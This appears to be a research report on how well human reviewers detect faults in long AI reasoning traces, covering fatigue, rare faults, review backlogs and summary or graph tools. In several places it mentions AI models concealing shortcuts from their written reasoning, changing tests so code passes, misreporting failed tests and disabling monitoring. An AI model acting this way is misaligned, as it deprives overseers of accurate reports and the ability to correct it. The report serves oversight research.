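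Participants also described how they had used the assistant. In the full-trace group, 35% relied on it as their main source of answers and checked little themselves. Another 31% let the reasoning guide them through the problem. Only 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning, which is closest to what a reviewer should do. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and some of them asked the model to shorten it.

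### How hard the reading feels

The workload scores in the table come from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The three groups' scores were within two points of each other, and Fernandes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

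Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a much larger difference when reading was the task itself. They showed 100 people five questions about the timing of events, with the model's answer and some account of the reasoning. A quarter of the participants saw DeepSeek R1's original traces. The others saw summaries of at most about 100 words, explanations that a model wrote afterwards, or short derivations generated by a program. Participants rated three of the NASA-TLX items, here on a scale up to 5:

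| | R1 trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program's derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The R1 traces also required significantly more effort than the program's derivations. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, participants rated the R1 traces 3.46 out of 5 and the summaries 4.54. Bhambri and colleagues did not ask anyone to find errors, so these ratings measure how unpleasant the traces were to read, not how well people reviewed them.

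The two results are compatible if workload depends on how closely people read. Participants who had to rate a trace largely had to work through it, while those solving logic problems could skim the trace and use its answer. A low workload score can therefore mean that a trace was easy to read or that the reader hardly read it. A team checking whether its reviewers are coping should also give them some traces with known faults and count how many of those faults they find.

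*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, to reasoning traces. The theory distinguishes mental effort caused by the difficulty of the task (intrinsic load) from effort caused by poor presentation (extraneous load). In a payroll task, understanding which tax rule applies to an extra payment is intrinsic load. Searching through forty pages of repeated calculations to find which rate the model used is extraneous load. Better presentation can reduce the searching, but the reviewer still has to understand the tax rule. The overall NASA-TLX score doesn't separate the two kinds of load, so it can't show how much of the burden a better layout would remove.

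### Memory, abandoned branches and fluent prose

Longer traces bring problems that hardly arise in four-step traces. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who had to understand a trace containing errors, find the wrong steps and explain what had caused them. Several complained that the trace was too long and repetitive to understand clearly. Four could not connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Participants also looked for errors in different places. One started with the plan, another with key assumptions and results, and a third with passages where the model repeated itself.

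Nine people are too few to establish how common these difficulties are, but the traces that Chen and colleagues examined show how they arise. In one, DeepSeek R1 was asked how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 baseball season. Early on, the model gave statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later it stated them as fact, although it had found no new evidence. A reader who has forgotten the earlier doubt sees only a confident statement. In a 27,000-token trace, a reader could reach that statement an hour after reading the doubt.

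Abandoned branches cause a different problem, because the reader has to keep track of which statements still count. In a 97-step arithmetic trace, the model borrowed one from the thousands column but forgot to reduce the digit there. This eventually gave it a digit of 10, which is impossible, and it went back several times to adjust other digits. In the clinic trace in the first section, the model replaces only one value, the 63 patients, and it does so in the sentence right after that value appears.

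A branch can also end without a result. In the baseball trace, the model gathered facts about another player, Roy White, and then dropped him without making the comparison that would have ruled him in or out. Nothing in that passage is false, so the reader has to notice that a step is missing, and it is easy to assume that the model dealt with it elsewhere.

Fluent prose may also make people less critical. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants said yes, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, but only 56% of their judgements were right. When they said no, they judged 36% of the answers to be correct, and 67% of their judgements were right.

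Fernandes and colleagues found something similar in people's opinions of their own work. Participants who found the assistant more interesting and enjoyable to use overestimated their scores more, and this explained part of the difference between the groups. Trust in the AI explained little more once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. This is a correlation, so people who felt they were doing well may simply have enjoyed the session more.

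Memory load, abandoned branches and fluency are plausible reasons why reviewers miss faults in long traces. No experiment here varied one of them while holding everything else constant, so it is unclear how much each contributes. They still suggest some sensible habits, such as writing down the model's uncertain assumptions while reading and working out an answer before looking at the model's.

### Which step led to which

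An investigator often wants to know why a model did something, which is harder than finding a wrong step. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one. They used traces from two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, on simple maths problems. To find the right answers, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

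Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace had influenced a later one. Each question offered four choices, only one of them correct, and showed how the later sentence would have changed without that influence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. When at least half the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time, so asking several reviewers would not have solved the problem.

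In one question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started planning what to find instead. The natural choice is the sentence in which the model restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but removing it made no real difference, presumably because the model could still see the figure in the original question.

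In this example, someone who picks the sentence with the 60 metres is right about the logic and wrong only about what made the model write its next sentence, so the result does not mean that people can't follow an argument. Both models solved all the problems correctly, and Levy and colleagues did not test whether removing a sentence changed the final answer. A labeller who checks whether each step follows from the previous ones has little reason to worry about the 29%. The figure matters more to an investigator who reads that a model "considered the deadline and therefore skipped the test" and concludes that the deadline was the cause. Removing the deadline and running the model again is a safer way to find out.

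People don't agree with each other about which steps are important, either. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step contributed most to the final answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats. So two reviewers who skim the same trace for its key steps may read different parts of it.

### Faults that the model never writes down

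Some faults do not appear in the trace. A reader can catch an arithmetic mistake by checking the step that contains it, but if a model takes a forbidden shortcut and never mentions it, even careful reading will not reveal the shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives an example from a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which might have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

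For a reviewer who has only the trace, the hit rate is a product of two shares:

**hit rate = share of faults written in the trace × share of written faults that the reviewer recognises**

If 10% of faults go unmentioned in the trace, a reviewer who recognises every written fault has a hit rate of 90%, and one who recognises 70% of them has a hit rate of 63%. If 40% go unmentioned, these rates fall to 60% and 42%. More time, a second reading or a second reviewer can raise only the share of written faults that people recognise.

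The limit is less strict for reviewers who have the full transcript. If an agent changed a test so that its code would pass, the transcript includes the change even when the reasoning never mentions it. The reviewer then has to find it among the agent's actions, with more text to read and less help from the model's reasoning.

### From four steps to 27,000 tokens

The experiments with planted errors used traces far shorter than those reviewers now face. Even the 13 traces that Chen and colleagues had annotators label averaged only 156 sentences, whereas a trace of 27,000 tokens has about 1,350, assuming 15 words per sentence.

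Reviewers cannot have the same false-alarm rate per step on long traces as on short ones. Lim and colleagues' participants flagged 14% of sound traces with an average of 3.8 steps, which is about a 4% chance of a false alarm per step. If that chance stayed the same and each step were independent, a reader would flag 98% of sound traces with 100 steps. Reviewers of long traces therefore have to demand stronger evidence before they object to a step, and they will miss some real errors as a result.

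The hit rate probably falls with length too, because reviewers have more to remember and tire over hours of work. But professional reviewers know more about the subject than most of these participants, and they can reread a passage or look something up. A fault in a long run also tends to have consequences, such as a failed test or an impossible number, which give the reader more chances to notice it. None of the experiments gave people anything like 85 minutes with one trace, so the net effect is unknown.

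For planning, a 70% detection rate is a reasonable assumption for faults that the model has written down and the reviewer can check. This is slightly below the 73.5% that Zhou and colleagues measured on short solutions, and is probably optimistic for a long trace. Where the reviewer cannot check the content independently, 45% is closer to what Palod and colleagues found. Each figure then has to be multiplied by the share of faults that appear in the trace.

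These assumptions make a large difference to what a week of reading achieves. A reviewer with 30 hours can read 21 flagged traces of 27,000 tokens, and at the precision in the earlier example about five of them are faulty:

| | Hit rate | Faulty traces recognised in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer can check the content, all faults written down | 70% | 3.6 |
| Reviewer can check the content, an assumed 40% of faults not written down | 42% | 2.2 |
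| Reviewer cannot check the content, all faults written down | 45% | 2.3 |
| Reviewer cannot check the content, an assumed 40% of faults not written down | 27% | 1.4 |

A developer could therefore gain as much from assigning traces to reviewers who know the subject as from giving less knowledgeable reviewers 50% more hours.

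## How fatigue, rare faults and rising volume change reviewers' performance

The 70% hit rate suggested above comes from people who checked a few short solutions, most of them wrong, and had no queue waiting. Someone who reviews traces for 30 hours a week gets tired, meets few faults and usually has more to read than time to read it. Psychologists have studied tiredness and rare targets for decades, mostly with radar-like displays, X-rays and letters on a screen. Software companies now have records of what reviewers do when work piles up. None of this evidence comes from people reading a 27,000-token argument, so it is a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

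### Time on task

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force needed to know how long a radar operator could keep a good watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated the job in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. Participants watched a clock hand that jumped about once a second, and pressed a button whenever they saw one of its occasional double jumps. They missed more double jumps as the two-hour session went on, and their performance fell most steeply in the first half hour.

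Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% during the watch in one early experiment, and from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours in two others. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on how people were doing could restore performance, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second pause every five minutes removed most of the decline.

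A hit rate can fall for several reasons, and the false-alarm rate helps to tell them apart. The table starts from the reviewer in the first section's example and shows three ways that the hit rate could fall to 62%:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer | 75% | 10% |
| Demands more evidence before objecting | 62% | 5% |
| Takes in only 83% of the traces | 62% | 8% |
| Has become worse at telling faulty from sound | 62% | 18% |

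The second and fourth rows use signal detection theory, which assumes that every trace arouses some amount of suspicion, and that faulty traces arouse more on average. The reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty traces and for sound ones, in standard deviations:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

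Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the fresh reviewer, d′ is 0.67 + 1.28 = 1.95. If the reviewer raises the threshold until they object to only 5% of sound traces, d′ stays at 1.95 and the hit rate falls to 62%.

Researchers still disagree about which of these happens during a long watch. See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in such experiments raise hardly any false alarms to begin with. If false alarms can't fall further, a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a new experiment by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. If that is right, a tired reviewer could still recognise an error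 after a break.

The older dispute is about why people's attention fails. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* divides the theories into overload and underload. On the overload view, keeping watch is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. On the underload view, it is so dull that the mind wanders. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* lists evidence for overload. Performance declines more steeply on harder tasks, and lack of sleep seems to worsen the decline. But Lupiáñez and colleagues also describe recent experiments in which people who were more motivated or interested let their minds wander less and kept up their performance better, which is hard to explain if their mental resources had simply run out. They conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline.

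Both views support shorter sessions. If boredom is a large part of the problem, alternating trace review with other work, or showing reviewers what happened to the faults they reported, should also help.

### Whether readers tire in the same way

Mackworth's participants had to catch a signal that lasted only a moment, whereas a reviewer can reread a sentence. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when the signal stays visible. Some researchers who closely simulated radar and sonar work also found no steady decline over two-hour watches. Reviewers also set their own pace, and following an argument occupies the mind more than watching a clock hand does.

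However, a reader can look over a page without following it, and may not notice that they need to go back. Studies of annotators, people who label text, are closer to trace review than the clock test is, although most of the texts they label are short.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. In later batches, two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which may mean they were labelling without paying much attention.

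Speed does not explain the fall in agreement, which was sharpest after the students' speed had levelled off. They took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high.

The work lasted from mid-March to late May, so this was not fatigue within one long session. The later batches also coincided with tests and the end of term, and the students spread them over more days. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students worked separately, so it is not obvious why working at the same time would make them agree. The higher agreement may only reflect the early batches, which they finished quickly. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because three tired people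 can agree on the wrong label.

Practice can counteract fatigue. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence and later repeated part of the work. They were faster the second time, and agreement hardly changed, from 0.319 to 0.327. Among experts it rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405. So a reviewer may do better in their second month than in their first, even if their performance still drops late in the day.

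*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, which is the best available figure for a single session. The last third of a 27,000-token trace begins after about 57 minutes of reading, and in the search runs described earlier, nearly half of the decisive errors came in the last third. A reviewer who reads straight through may therefore begin to tire just as they reach the most important part, so a break at around 50 minutes seems worthwhile.

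### One eight-hour reader or two four-hour readers

Suppose a fresh reviewer has a hit rate of 70%. No experiment here followed readers for eight hours, so the two patterns of decline below are assumptions. In the first, the hit rate drops to 60% after half an hour and stays there, roughly as in the clock test. In the second, it falls by three points every hour, from 70% in the first hour to 49% in the eighth.

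| Average hit rate | One reader, eight hours | Two readers, four hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Early drop, then level | 60.6% | 61.3% |
| Steady decline | 59.5% | 65.5% |

If the decline comes early, splitting the day between two readers barely helps, because both spend most of their time at the lower rate. Frequent short breaks would help more. If the decline is steady, two readers find 10% more faults than one. At the precision in the first section's example, eight hours of reading covers about 1.4 faulty traces, so the gain is one extra fault every 12 working days.

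The length of the traces can cancel that gain. One person can finish five 85-minute traces in eight hours. Two people working four hours each can finish only two apiece, with 70 minutes left over for each. They can use that time to start a third, but they then have to remember what they read when they continue the next day. If they don't start it, the team completes four traces instead of five, and that loss outweighs the benefit of fresher reading. A long lunch break for the single reader would avoid this problem if it restores attention as well as Mackworth's half-hour break did.

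### Rare faults

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images of baggage for dangerous objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The images were no harder in the second case, and people had no less time. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means what this report calls the fault rate.

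The usual explanation for these misses is that when targets are rare, people are quicker to stop looking and answer that nothing is there, and they want more evidence before they call something a target. In trace review, stopping early would mean skimming the rest of the trace, and wanting more evidence would mean deciding that an odd step is probably fine.

Wanting more evidence before reporting a fault is often sensible. Suppose the fresh reviewer above reads 1,000 unfiltered traces, of which 20 are faulty. With the original criterion, the reviewer reports 15 faulty traces and 98 sound ones, so only 13% of the reports are right. With the stricter criterion, those numbers fall to 12 and 49, and 20% of the reports are right. Colleagues who have to follow up the reports will probably prefer the stricter criterion. But the developer may prefer the original criterion if one of the three additional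 faulty traces missed shows an agent disabling its own monitoring.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, showed no clear advantage over novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small experiments reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

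The most relevant experiment for professional review took place in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, too small a change for anyone to notice. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

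| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Fifteen cancers went unreported in ordinary work, and seven of those were found by all six radiologists in the study session. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the share of cancers was not the only difference, since one setting was a clinic and the other a test. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. If the radiologists had only become stricter in the clinic, with the same ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, the formula for d′ predicts that false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10%. They fell to 20%. This could be chance, as there were only 50 healthy cases, but some of the misses in the clinic may have come from haste or wandering attention.

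Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention is the main reason people miss rare targets. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time and tracked how often their minds wandered. If they are right, rarity and fatigue cause misses partly for the same reason, and breaks should help with both.

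Reviewers' performance also depends on how rare each kind of target is. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's data from a phone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A filter that raises the overall fault rate may therefore do little to help reviewers find the rarest faults. If a quarter of flagged traces contain a fault, but nearly all the faults are failed tests that the agent reported as passed, the reviewer may still overlook an attempt to copy a password.

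The reviewers' 70% hit rate needs adjusting for unfiltered traces, where faults are rarer. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists found 88% of cancers when cancers were common and 70% when they were rare, a fall of about a fifth. The same proportional fall would reduce the reviewers' hit rate to about 56%. Mammograms are a poor guide to arguments, though, because a radiologist looks for a visible mark and a reader has to follow a chain of steps. A reader who follows each step may notice a contradiction without looking for one, which would reduce the effect of rarity. One who reads for the gist could do worse than the radiologists.

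### Planted test items

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Making reviewers scroll to the end of a trace before they can approve it probably won't help much either.

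Planted targets work better, and airports already use them. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues had people search for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In some blocks, one display in four was a test with a planted target, followed by feedback. In one experiment with 32 students, the hit rate on real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms.

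Eye tracking showed that planting targets helped because the students looked earlier at shapes resembling the planted target. They did not inspect more of each display, and they were no readier to call an item a target. In another experiment, planting only one of the two letters brought no benefit for the other. This is a serious limit for trace review, because planted arithmetic errors might make reviewers better at finding arithmetic errors without helping them detect deception, and a developer can't plant examples of a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

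Feedback to reviewers has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted targets, and their last experiment suggests that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. A review team could therefore tell reviewers which planted faults they missed, without telling them they were right each time they passed a sound trace.

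Planted traces also take up reading time. If one trace in four were a test, a reviewer who can read 21 a week would spend about seven hours on five planted traces. Even if the hit rate on the other 16 rose as much as it did for the students, the reviewer would recognise about 15% fewer real faults than with no planted traces. On these figures, planting increases the number of real faults recognised only if fewer than one trace in ten is a test.

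The airport method avoids most of this extra work, because the screener has to look at the bag anyway. A developer could insert an error into a trace that is already due for review, then reveal it and ask the reviewer for a verdict on the rest. Making the error convincing is difficult, because later steps in a real trace build on an error, and an inserted one stands out unless someone rewrites everything that follows.

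*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 experiment, found that inserting test cases did not raise detection above the level reached by having two people screen each case. But a second reviewer adds 85 minutes to every trace. Even if test cases don't improve performance, they can show whether a reviewer's hit rate falls over a day or a month.

### When work arrives faster than people can read it

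Software companies have run into this problem early. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the changes join the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the monthly average had risen from 21 pull requests per developer to 44.

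| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests approved without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |

These shares are of a total that grew 3.1-fold, so for every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had 310 after. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer commented on roughly as many as before. Silent approvals rose from 50 to about 155, and pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful reading to give, and the extra work got only a glance or no human review.

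Some of the fall in human review was due to company policy, because late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers also don't seem to have approved AI-written changes without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

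The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Less human review may have done no harm, either because the AI code was good enough or because the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. It may also be that human reviewers had never prevented many reverts, if most of their comments concerned style or design.

Reverts may also be too crude a measure, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were reading the code. A security hole or a confusing design can sit in a product for years, while the study ended only ten months after the order to double output. Developers can also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. He and colleagues checked for this and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, though the study could not tell whether the fix concerned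 the same code. They seem right to conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and to leave open the possibility of slower damage. The result is even less reassuring for trace review, because an agent that hides something from its monitors may still produce working code, which nobody would have a reason to revert.

This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but reviewers elsewhere have also become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. But by June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for the rest. Some of that fall may be harmless, since longer changes can contain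 more routine code. The fall for code without detectable AI use suggests that a large volume of AI work leaves reviewers less attention for other code, though developers may also have used AI without leaving a trace.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with no ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for code that people wrote without AI.

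### Approving out of habit

Silent approvals may also come from habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless requests may approve the 201st without reading it. Unlike overload, this could happen even if the reviewer had plenty of time.

The laboratory evidence is suggestive. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from an 80-minute watch in which people detected fewer signals towards the end when events came in quick succession. In a separate experiment, the brain responded less strongly to repeated sounds when they came close together. Jane Mackworth, an early vigilance researcher, attributed the vigilance decrement partly to habituation. But a request to approve an agent's action is much more complex than a beep. Each request differs a little, and the reviewer may have reasons to distrust it.

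The data from He and colleagues cannot separate the effect of habit from that of lack of time, because reviewers at the company had both more requests and less time for each. A team could test this by giving some reviewers half as many traces for a few weeks. If those reviewers write more comments and find more planted faults, they were short of time. If they keep approving at the same speed, more time won't help, and the team should send fewer harmless requests or vary who receives them.

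A reviewer with 30 hours can read 21 flagged traces in full. If 42 are flagged, the reviewer has about 43 minutes for each, enough to read half of every trace or skim all of it at about 470 words a minute. If faults are spread evenly and the reviewer reads half of each trace with normal care, they will find about as many as before. The log will show 42 reviewed traces instead of 21, even though the unread halves add up to 21 full traces. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and deciding in advance which work can go through without a human reader. For traces, that means recording which parts the reviewer read, so that a quick approval doesn't count as a full 85-minute reading.

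## Summaries, maps and AI-written reports in place of the full trace

A 1,000-word summary of a 27,000-token trace takes about four minutes to read, compared with 85 minutes for the trace itself. A reviewer with 30 hours a week could therefore get through 21 traces or more than 400 summaries. A graph of the steps, an index of labelled passages or a report by an AI agent can save time in the same way. All of these substitutes leave something out, and it may be the fault. The hit rate therefore depends partly on what the substitute preserves:

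**hit rate = share of faults still visible in the substitute × share of visible faults that the reviewer recognises**

Summaries can hide most faults and still be useful because they save so much time. Suppose 2% of traces are faulty, one fault in five is visible in the summary, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the visible faults. The reviewer also has to check every summary that looks suspicious, including 10% of those with no visible fault.

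| What the reviewer reads in a 30-hour week | Traces covered | Faulty traces recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 21 | 0.3 |
| Summaries, plus the full trace whenever one looks suspicious | 140 | 0.4 |
| Summaries with links to the trace, at five minutes per check | 380 | 1.1 |

Summaries alone barely help, because the reviewer still spends most of the week reading full traces that turn out to be sound. Links that take the reviewer straight to the relevant passage provide most of the gain.

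The calculation assumes that there are always more traces to read. An investigator with only one transcript saves time by reading a summary, but has a four in five chance of missing the fault. The calculation also assumes that summaries omit faults at random. If they always leave out tax rates, a reviewer can read all 380 summaries without finding a wrong rate.

### Summaries

A model can summarise a trace directly or, if the trace is too long to read at once, summarise it in pieces and then summarise those summaries. A contradiction between two distant pieces can appear in the final summary only if the summaries of both pieces keep the relevant details.

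An accurate summary can still hide a mistake. In the Interlock payroll task, the model used the wrong tax rate. The summary "The model deducted tax from the extra payment" would be true but wouldn't reveal the error. A summary could also easily omit the model's doubts, for example by including the statistics from the baseball trace without the model's early warning that they were uncertain.

Most people can't check a summary against the full trace because they never see the trace. A summary alone may be enough for someone who wants a rough idea of how the model approached a question, but a reviewer can't use it to confirm a fault. It may also make people too trusting. In the 559-person experiment, summaries raised trust in the AI without improving scores.

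### Graphs of the steps

A graph shows the steps in a trace and how they connect. ReasonDiag, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, first splits a trace into sentences. A language model assigns each sentence a role, such as making a plan, recalling a fact or calculating, and picks out those that make checkable claims. For each claim, the model identifies the earlier sentences it depends on. Another program searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and a logic solver tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

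The tool shows each step as a circle, with lines connecting premises to conclusions. It marks suspected errors and the later steps that depend on them in red. A mathematics student used it on the 97-step arithmetic trace described earlier. She started at the wrong answer and followed the red lines back to the original borrowing mistake.

This works only if the links have been found. Chen and colleagues find premises with a method from earlier work, where it identified 90% of them. If the misses are independent, all ten links in a ten-link chain will be found only about 35% of the time. The reader may not notice a missing link, because the two steps it should connect will simply look unrelated.

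ReasonDiag's error detector also gives the reader extra work. On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, it found an average of 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. GPT-5, when simply asked to judge each sentence, found 66% of the wrong steps, and 43% of the steps it marked were wrong. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms came in bursts, because wrongly marking an early step made it more likely to mark the steps that depended on it. A reader who finds the source of a burst can dismiss the whole group, so the false alarms add less work than they would if each had to be checked separately.

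Sixteen people from a university tried ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One complained that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors people found or how long they took, and nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so we know that people liked the tool but not whether it made them better reviewers. A 27,000-token trace has about 14 times as many sentences as the arithmetic trace, so crossing lines would be a much bigger problem.

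The 125-person experiment on school maths problems had a comparison group, so it is better evidence that interactive displays can help, but its solutions were very short.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents a similar tool for coding agents. A program extracts each command and uses rules to label it as finding the bug, changing the code or validating the change. It then merges repeated commands into a single node. Clicking a node shows the agent's reasoning, the command and the result in full.

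Across 3,973 runs, the average record had 35,664 lines and the average graph had about 35 nodes. At six characters a word, the record would take about 36 hours to read. But the compression, about 1,000 lines to a node, depends heavily on how the agent software keeps its records:

| Software running Claude Sonnet 4 | Lines in the average record | Nodes in the average graph | Lines per node |
|---|---|---|---|
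| SWE-agent | 144,587 | 46 | 3,110 |
| OpenHands | 2,004 | 60 | 33 |

The OpenHands runs produced larger graphs from records about 70 times shorter. A high compression figure may therefore mean only that the original record was very repetitive.

The graph also shows mainly what the agent did. The size of an arrowhead shows how much the agent wrote before a command, but the reader has to click to see the text. If an agent misreads the problem and then runs ordinary commands, its graph will look ordinary.

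Jyu and colleagues asked five people to search sets of 25 runs, first with a text viewer and then with the graphs. Participants had ten minutes for five tasks, such as finding a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times. They got 2 of 25 answers right with the text viewer and 21 of 25 with the graphs. Everyone used the graphs second, when they already knew the tasks, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A short script could have answered most of the questions. None of the tasks required participants to judge whether the agent's reasoning was sound, so the result applies more to navigating a collection of runs than to finding faults.

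### Searchable indexes and labelled passages

An index keeps the full text and helps people find the passages they need. The simplest kind searches for words. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, looked for refusals in tests of hacking skills by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but the researchers found others with different wording when they read the transcripts. A language model can recognise a refusal however it is worded, but it can also label passages wrongly. Someone who reads only the labelled passages will notice the false alarms but not the passages the model missed.

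Two widely used tools combine search with labels from models. Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout, developed with UK AISI, runs scanners over thousands of transcripts. A scanner is a search pattern or a question put to a model, and users can check its results against examples that people have labelled. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, can also check every run against a fixed definition, but it is more helpful to people who don't yet know what they are looking for. For example, a user can ask why an agent keeps failing, and Docent's own agent reads the runs and writes a report.

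The reports come with a reading plan, which lets the user trace a claim back to the runs that support it. But Transluce warns that each step of the plan can cite only what it received directly. If one step takes notes on 50 runs and the next compares the notes, the comparison can cite the notes but not the passages behind them. A reviewer who wants to check the comparison has to go back through the notes first.

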